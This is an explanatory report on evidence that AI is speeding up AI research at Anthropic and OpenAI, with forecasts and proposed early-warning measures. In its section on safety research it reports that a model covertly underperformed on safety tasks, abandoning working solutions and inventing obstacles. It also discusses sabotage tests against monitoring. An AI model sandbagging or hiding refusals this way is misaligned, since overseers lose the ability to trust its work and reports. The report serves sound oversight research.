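An increase in discoveries would be a more direct sign of faster research than higher test scores. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs in public records that language models had raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records are incomplete for AI research because companies keep many of their best algorithms secret.

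### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how their staff use AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That daily amount had stayed flat for four years before rising in 2025.

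Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation, and it found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two or three days. The success rates are uncertain because a Claude model judged them and the mix of tasks changed over time.

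OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

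The figure of 3.1 measures agents' running time, and an hour of that can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

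Other OpenAI records track research more directly. In August 2026, researchers who ran experiments ran more of them per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Some of that increase must come from the company's computing power, which also grew a great deal. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

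### Staff estimates

Companies can also ask their staff how much more they produce with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold increase in staff productivity from AI is very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic should be just as happy to give up AI if every employee could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking.

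METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from that model was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

Part of the difficulty is that people can mean different things by productivity. In its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful the work is to the person, their team or their managers). The two can differ greatly. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no one would have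 spent four years on it, so the fixes were worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's normal work.

### Why more code does not bring equally faster progress

Code is one input to research, and research is one input to AI progress. At each step, the effect of having more code shrinks because other inputs have not grown as quickly.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code raises a researcher's total output. One standard assumption is that coding and all other work matter equally and that output depends on the two multiplied together. Output would then be about 2.8 times as high (the square root of 8) if researchers choose and interpret experiments no faster than before. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled output per researcher, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of the new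 code were padding, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and the same formula would give a doubling of output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the simple assumption that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so if each researcher produces 2.8 times as much, algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast.

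Models improve both because algorithms get better and because companies keep training them with more compute. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. On the same assumptions, algorithms that improve 1.7 times as fast would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

| Step | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times |
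| Output per researcher | 2.8 times |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.7 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.3 to 1.5 times |

This rough calculation leaves out AI's contributions besides code, such as suggesting experiments, which would raise the result, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lower it. But an eightfold increase in code is clearly compatible with a modest increase in the pace of progress.

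### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring the pace of progress directly is better, and METR had an unusual chance to do so inside a leading company. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part, considers the result the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the assessment.

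The main measurement that METR was able to publish uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models that the company has not released. METR compared how quickly scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

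| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace, or nearly two years' worth in one year. The confidence interval suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain this. But the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of method. Other reasonable methods all show some acceleration, ranging from barely noticeable to almost a tripling of the pace.

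METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration came from the scores catching up with real ability. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Their scores would then be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic was really improving, and 1.4 could be too low.

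The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily check the answer. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complicated work. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's tests are also close to saturation.

Anthropic had given a more cautious estimate in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The difference between just under two and about two matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, which Cotra thinks the company has already crossed.

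### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress is evidence of a self-improvement loop only if AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

This guess is much less certain than the acceleration itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about the role of AI, and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. METR thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the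 most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training models to reason as OpenAI did, a year later. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024, but a similar one in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. This theory would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since some of them had already sped up during the earlier period.

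Another possibility is that a single large model accounts for much of the change. Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A larger model brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later, but a company cannot keep increasing size at that rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also fits the data well. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. METR's finding about training compute also counts against model size as the main cause, although size could still explain part of the gain.

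These explanations imply different paces of progress from here. If the cause was reasoning training, the pace should stay near its new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If it was one large model, the pace should fall back. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising as models improve. Another year of scores would help a great deal in telling these apart, but that is a long time to wait if the third is right.

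Staff productivity is a quicker check. Cotra reasons that doubling the overall pace would at first have required AI to make researchers about four to nine times as productive. She thinks it would now require perhaps ten times, because researchers have since used up the easier ideas. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, some estimates were as high as 12 times, but METR gave the polls little weight because staff had not thought carefully about their answers.

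Ten times is far above the 2.8 times that Kwa's calculation gives for the spring, and above the median of four times in Anthropic's March poll. Better models might have closed some of the gap by October. But if AI had raised the overall pace to only 1.3 times, researchers would need to be just 2.1 to 2.6 times as productive under the same formula, which is much closer to the earlier figures. METR's 80% therefore seems plausible only if AI now helps Anthropic's researchers far more than it did in the spring, or if progress depends less on compute for experiments than Cotra assumes.

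### The missing evidence

METR may have had good answers to these questions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

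The reason for the redactions is credible, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help any competitor. But the redactions also hide why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to trust its judgement on the most important point. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

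METR disclosed other reasons for caution. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot check this finding, and it does not show that recursive self-improvement can already sustain itself.

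### Whether safety research speeds up too

Faster AI research would be less dangerous if safety research sped up equally. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

The agents that worked on weak supervision show that AI can help with at least some safety problems, but OpenAI has found a reason to doubt that it always will. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost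 no difference.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Researchers would then at least have known to do the work another way, whereas OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the covert refusals. Records of agent hours and lines of code would not show them either, because the agent kept running and writing code.

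## What researchers and forecasters expect

Tests and company records cover only what AI has done so far, and the growth models depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. So forecasts of when AI will take over AI research, and whether progress will then surge, rely partly on judgement. The published forecasts are about different events, so some figures that seem to conflict are compatible.

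### Interviews with AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

These 25 people do not represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Researchers who never think about the subject had little chance of being included.

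Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Field and colleagues do not report how many expected an intelligence explosion. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The interviewers defined an explosion loosely, as exponential growth that eventually continues without people. Some measures of AI already grow exponentially, so a participant could expect an explosion in this sense without expecting years of progress to fit into months.

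Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the field, because even experts cannot recognise such ideas in advance. But the student also expected AI to find much more efficient training methods within a year or two. One company researcher expected gradual change and objected to the idea that self-improvement will suddenly start working one day.

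Participants explained the split in several ways. People inside the companies had seen earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be wrong. Sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to join. Academics can damage their reputations by discussing an intelligence explosion. All of these explanations may be true, so a researcher's employer is a poor guide to who is right.

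Field and colleagues also asked participants which milestones would change their minds. Participants mentioned coding ability most often. One researcher would look for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Another wanted to see AI propose a new post-training method that works on a model with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Agents in Anthropic's test on weak supervision did something similar, but only on a small scale. A third participant was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours. METR is already running out of tasks that are long enough, so AI could pass that milestone before anyone can confirm it.

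### The chance of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) asked a much more precise question in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight "experts", who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who had outstanding records at predicting world events. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science.

They estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The study measured progress in effective compute. For example, if a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, that counts as a fourfold gain.

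The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. In groups this small, replacing one or two participants could noticeably change the median. METR calls the results only suggestive and reports that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

The deadline also makes the question's condition harder to meet than it sounds. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If 2027 brought two years' worth of progress at the old pace, 2028 would have to bring four. Someone who expected an explosion in late 2028 could therefore reasonably have given a low answer. METR later estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, but that estimate covers one company and uses a later baseline, so it doesn't mean that the world is two-thirds of the way to the question's threshold.

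The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to society. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. Superforecasters gave each a median probability below 0.5%, while experts gave each more than 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

Experts generally assumed that such fast progress would mean AI as capable as people across most work, which would transform energy use. Superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent this. Their case is strong on energy, because power stations and factories take years to build however good the software is. But AI could transform computer security without visibly changing energy use, so their low forecasts are a poor guide to how much governments would have to respond to.

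### Forecasts and targets from AI companies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes being able to tell a system to "Make a better version of yourself" and having it do so "completely autonomously". This would be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, at least for one round.

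Clark's forecast does not specify how much better the successor would be or how long building it would take. An AI system could train a slightly better one while a shortage of compute kept overall progress well below three times its old pace. So Clark's 60% and the superforecasters' 8% could both be sound.

Recent figures give Clark's forecast some support. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The remaining work, especially choosing goals, may be harder to automate. Clark has access to internal evidence that outsiders lack, but also has a stake in the forecast. Axios calls the announcement partly a "positioning play", because Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible AI company.

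OpenAI has set target dates instead of giving probabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced them in October 2025, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026). He thought it plausible that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards the second.

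OpenAI defined the first goal and judged whether it had met the goal, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. The second goal is more modest than Clark's forecast, because OpenAI's automated researcher would still work under human supervision.

A target also differs from a forecast because the company can choose to miss it. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it should not necessarily pursue a rapid version. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

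### AI 2027 and its record

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding in early 2027 and develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by the end of that year.

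The scenario contains many predictions that its authors could check. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most qualitative predictions were on track:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
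| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top US companies were within about 2 months of each other |

In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was roughly right that Chinese models would trail by six months, but China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had placed in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project also found that AI companies were less secure than in the scenario.

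This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, but it covers only the period before any intelligence explosion. Predictions about revenue and test scores can come true whether or not automated research later sets one off. The authors' own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to recursive self-improvement, was one of those that fell behind.

In the scenario, the surge lasts throughout 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would come 32 to 50 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

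### How the authors revised their dates

The AI Futures Project now mainly forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's forecasts moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

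The forecast for an automated coder moved earlier partly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on this requirement, which nobody knows how to set.

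Partly for this reason, the later update gives most weight to a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the calculation subtracts 1 from this factor to leave only AI's contribution, and assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in mid-2026, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how this time changes with other starting figures discussed in the update.

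| Present speed-up of coding | Doubling time | Months until 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff poll) | 5 months | 13 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 |
| 1.04 times (rough lower bound from METR's trial) | 5 months | 44 |

A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The added confidence seems only partly justified, since the same people chose the numbers for each method. They tried to choose them without first looking at the results, but concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland wrote for the AI Futures Project that the biggest difference outside the model between his and Kokotajlo's views on the automated coder is probably one of "vibes".

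A third author, Brendan, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder existing by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All these forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. They are estimates of when governments would have to be ready if nobody slowed down, rather than predictions of what will happen.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's forecasts, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected. It cited research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. Much of the evidence on compute and human work also points to research bottlenecks, while the other two reasons involve choices that technical trends do not capture. FutureSearch also cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in October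 2025 expected useful agents to take much longer because of the difficulty of "Actually making it work". A year after working on the scenario, FutureSearch found that many of the scenario's predictions had come uncomfortably close to reality.

### Predicting a break in the trend

Chan and colleagues extrapolate time horizons and suggest that AI will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is 5.4 doublings above the 12-hour time horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AI would reach 500 hours in mid-2027 at the recent pace they cite, one doubling every three months, and in spring 2029 at the older pace of one every seven months. Their date therefore allows for some slowdown from the recent pace. But METR's tasks are much better specified than most research, and AI with a 500-hour time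 horizon would still fail half of the tasks of that length.

Extrapolation can suggest when AI will reach a given level of ability if past growth continues, but not whether growth will change at that point. Forecasts that include a surge, such as the AI Futures model, assume a feedback loop that produces it, and a model with a weaker loop would fit the same past data.

Cautious forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. In a survey that ended in December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked participants to predict the best score AI would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score meant five of 15 problems solved, and that earlier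 models had together solved three, so the miss was less dramatic than it looks. Still, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

The more aggressive forecasts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons and Anthropic's staff surveys, and gives some weight to the private expectations of company researchers. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and Pachocki, use the same time horizons and cite *AI 2027*. If the time horizons are misleading, several of these forecasts will be wrong together.

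In its pilot, METR also asked forecasters in advance what evidence would change their minds. High scores on day-long research tasks would barely have changed either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected them. When participants assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

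## Early warning: what to measure, and who gets to see it

Forecasters cannot say when AI research might surge, so governments would have to notice the change as it happens, but checking can be slow. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came sixteen weeks after 15 July, the last date the report covered. Anthropic published the report 30 days after that date, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and METR's review followed 83 days later.

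Companies and governments could save much of this time. An evaluator inside a company could see results as they arrive, and if everyone agreed in advance what counts as a warning, there would be less to argue about afterwards. More frequent reports would also help, because under quarterly reporting a change that begins just after one report can stay hidden for three months.

### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. In September, a larger group, again with Chan as lead author, urged governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. The table covers the main candidate measures. Leading indicators change before AI progress speeds up, and lagging indicators change afterwards.

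| Indicator | What it could reveal | Leads or lags | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could take over more of the work | Leads | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Share of research done by AI | How much of the work AI has taken over | Lags automation, but can lead faster progress | The last few tasks may matter most |
| Pace of efficiency gains | Whether software is improving faster | Lags | Larger models can look like better ideas |
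| Generation time | Whether improvement rounds are getting shorter | Lags | Companies can choose where a round begins and ends |
| Split of research spending | Whether AI labour is replacing staff, and what limits progress | Lags automation, but can lead faster progress | Chip prices and large training runs also change it |

Test scores are cheap to collect, and companies already publish many of them. But Kinniment and colleagues find the relevant abilities increasingly hard to measure, which makes the scores less useful as a warning. A more informative test would give the same research tasks to AI alone, to people alone and to people working with AI. Once adding a person no longer improves on what AI does alone, a company has little reason to keep people involved. Such trials are expensive, though, and the results depend on how skilled the people are.

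The share of research done by AI is hard to measure because someone has to decide what counts as a contribution. Lines of code are easy to count but are a poor measure of research. Amdahl's law also implies that automating the last few tasks could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the share. The number of researchers is no better as a guide. Each person's work may become more valuable just before full automation, so a company close to that point might still be hiring.

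Efficiency gains measure progress more directly, but some methods save more compute in larger models. In March, Chan and colleagues cited a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A company could therefore record a fourfold gain just by training larger models. Measuring efficiency at several fixed scales would reveal this. A company could also report only the tests that suit its new methods, so someone else should choose the tests.

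Ord suggests that companies report generation times, which, unlike test scores, would show whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter. But each round yields only one number, so if three rounds take nine, seven and five months, it takes 21 months to see the pattern. A company could also make its rounds look shorter or longer by changing what it counts as a new model. Measuring each round from the day staff start using one model for research to the day they start using its successor would be harder to manipulate.

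The simplest spending measure is the share of the research budget that goes to computing instead of staff. This share should rise as AI replaces people, but it can also rise for other reasons. The table shows a hypothetical company's research spending in billions of dollars.

| | Staff | Experiments and training | Running AI researchers | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 2 | 7 | 1 | 80% |
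| Next year, with more AI labour | 2 | 7 | 6 | 87% |
| Next year, with more experiments | 2 | 12 | 1 | 87% |

The computing share is the same in both versions of next year, although AI labour grows sixfold in one and not at all in the other, so Chan and colleagues ask for spending figures split into three parts. These figures would also improve estimates of the returns to research effort, *r*, which nobody can calculate well from public data.

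Even an accurate measurement of the current pace would not settle the most important question, which is whether progress will keep accelerating after full automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that acceleration will continue afterwards. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still occur later. Governments would therefore need figures on experiments and spending as well as the overall pace.

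### Whether people can still check the work

A company might automate its research faster than it can check the results. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets.

One way to test part of this is to tell an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of the company's research environment, then count how often the company's monitoring catches it. The catch rate is useful to know, but it does not show how often an AI system would attempt sabotage without instructions. If agents do ten times as much work, and the rates of attempted sabotage and detection stay the same, ten times as many attempts will get through.

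Companies could also record real incidents, errors found in AI-written work, and how long each error took to find. These records lag because companies can't count an error until they find it. A fall in recorded incidents may mean that AI systems are behaving better or hiding more of what they do. Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval are easier to compile, and a company that lets agents launch large training runs has clearly automated a good deal. But practice can differ from the written rules if busy staff approve requests without reading them.

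*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also criticizes sabotage tests because they mainly show whether automated monitoring works, and reveal much less about whether the people in charge still understand the research. A company could pass every such test while its staff gradually lost the ability to judge what its agents were doing.

### Where to draw the line

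None of these figures comes with a threshold at which a company should act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the March proposals don't specify how much automation is too much, and that Anthropic has published figures on productivity and oversight without saying what levels would trigger limits.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can suggest code to an engineer or run a whole research programme. A threshold based only on the model's ability would treat these two very different situations alike.

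A Chinese proposal, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), draws several lines instead of one:

| Level | AI's role | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic improvement towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposing its own hypotheses and changing a system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
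| 4 | Most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, joint international evaluation |

An inspector could apply this scale by looking at what AI systems do, without waiting months for a trend to appear. But companies may already be high on it. In Anthropic's test on weak supervision, agents proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments, which comes close to level 3. One company can also be at level 2 in one project and level 4 in another. The scale also does not measure speed, so a company could stay at level 4 while its progress sped up from twice to ten times the old pace.

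The companies' thresholds mostly describe a model's effect on research. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much, relative to 2024, as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This help is hard to measure. Anthropic's policy, as Chan and colleagues quoted it in March, set the threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A ratio is easier to test, but it depends on the baseline. If progress in the best years of a period was 1.5 times the average, doubling the best pace means tripling the average.

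### Anthropic's threshold in practice

Anthropic's policy has since changed its baseline. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that automation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

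The condition about causes prevents one kind of false alarm. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, which came from reasoning models rather than automated research, might have triggered a threshold based on speed alone. But causes are harder to establish than speed, so the condition also gives a company more room to conclude that it has not reached the threshold.

Anthropic's judgement of these risks had already drawn criticism. Its February risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. It advised Anthropic to survey more staff,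 offer more detailed answers and report more leading indicators. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the argument inadequate.

The public version of the August report put the acceleration at less than twofold, but according to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

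METR was right about this. Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 1.5%, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful in itself. It matters only because the policy sets a threshold at 2, and readers of the public report could not tell how close the company was to it.

In its November review, METR judged that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold and that their catastrophic risk was low. These findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic may have met it almost four months earlier.

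The case shows that a threshold has to specify a standard of proof as well as a number. METR's later estimate was that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold is 2, a rule based on the best estimate would not trigger a warning. A rule that only requires the interval to include 2 would trigger one now, while a rule that requires the whole interval to be above 2 might take many more months. An early warning can reasonably require less proof, provided the response is mild.

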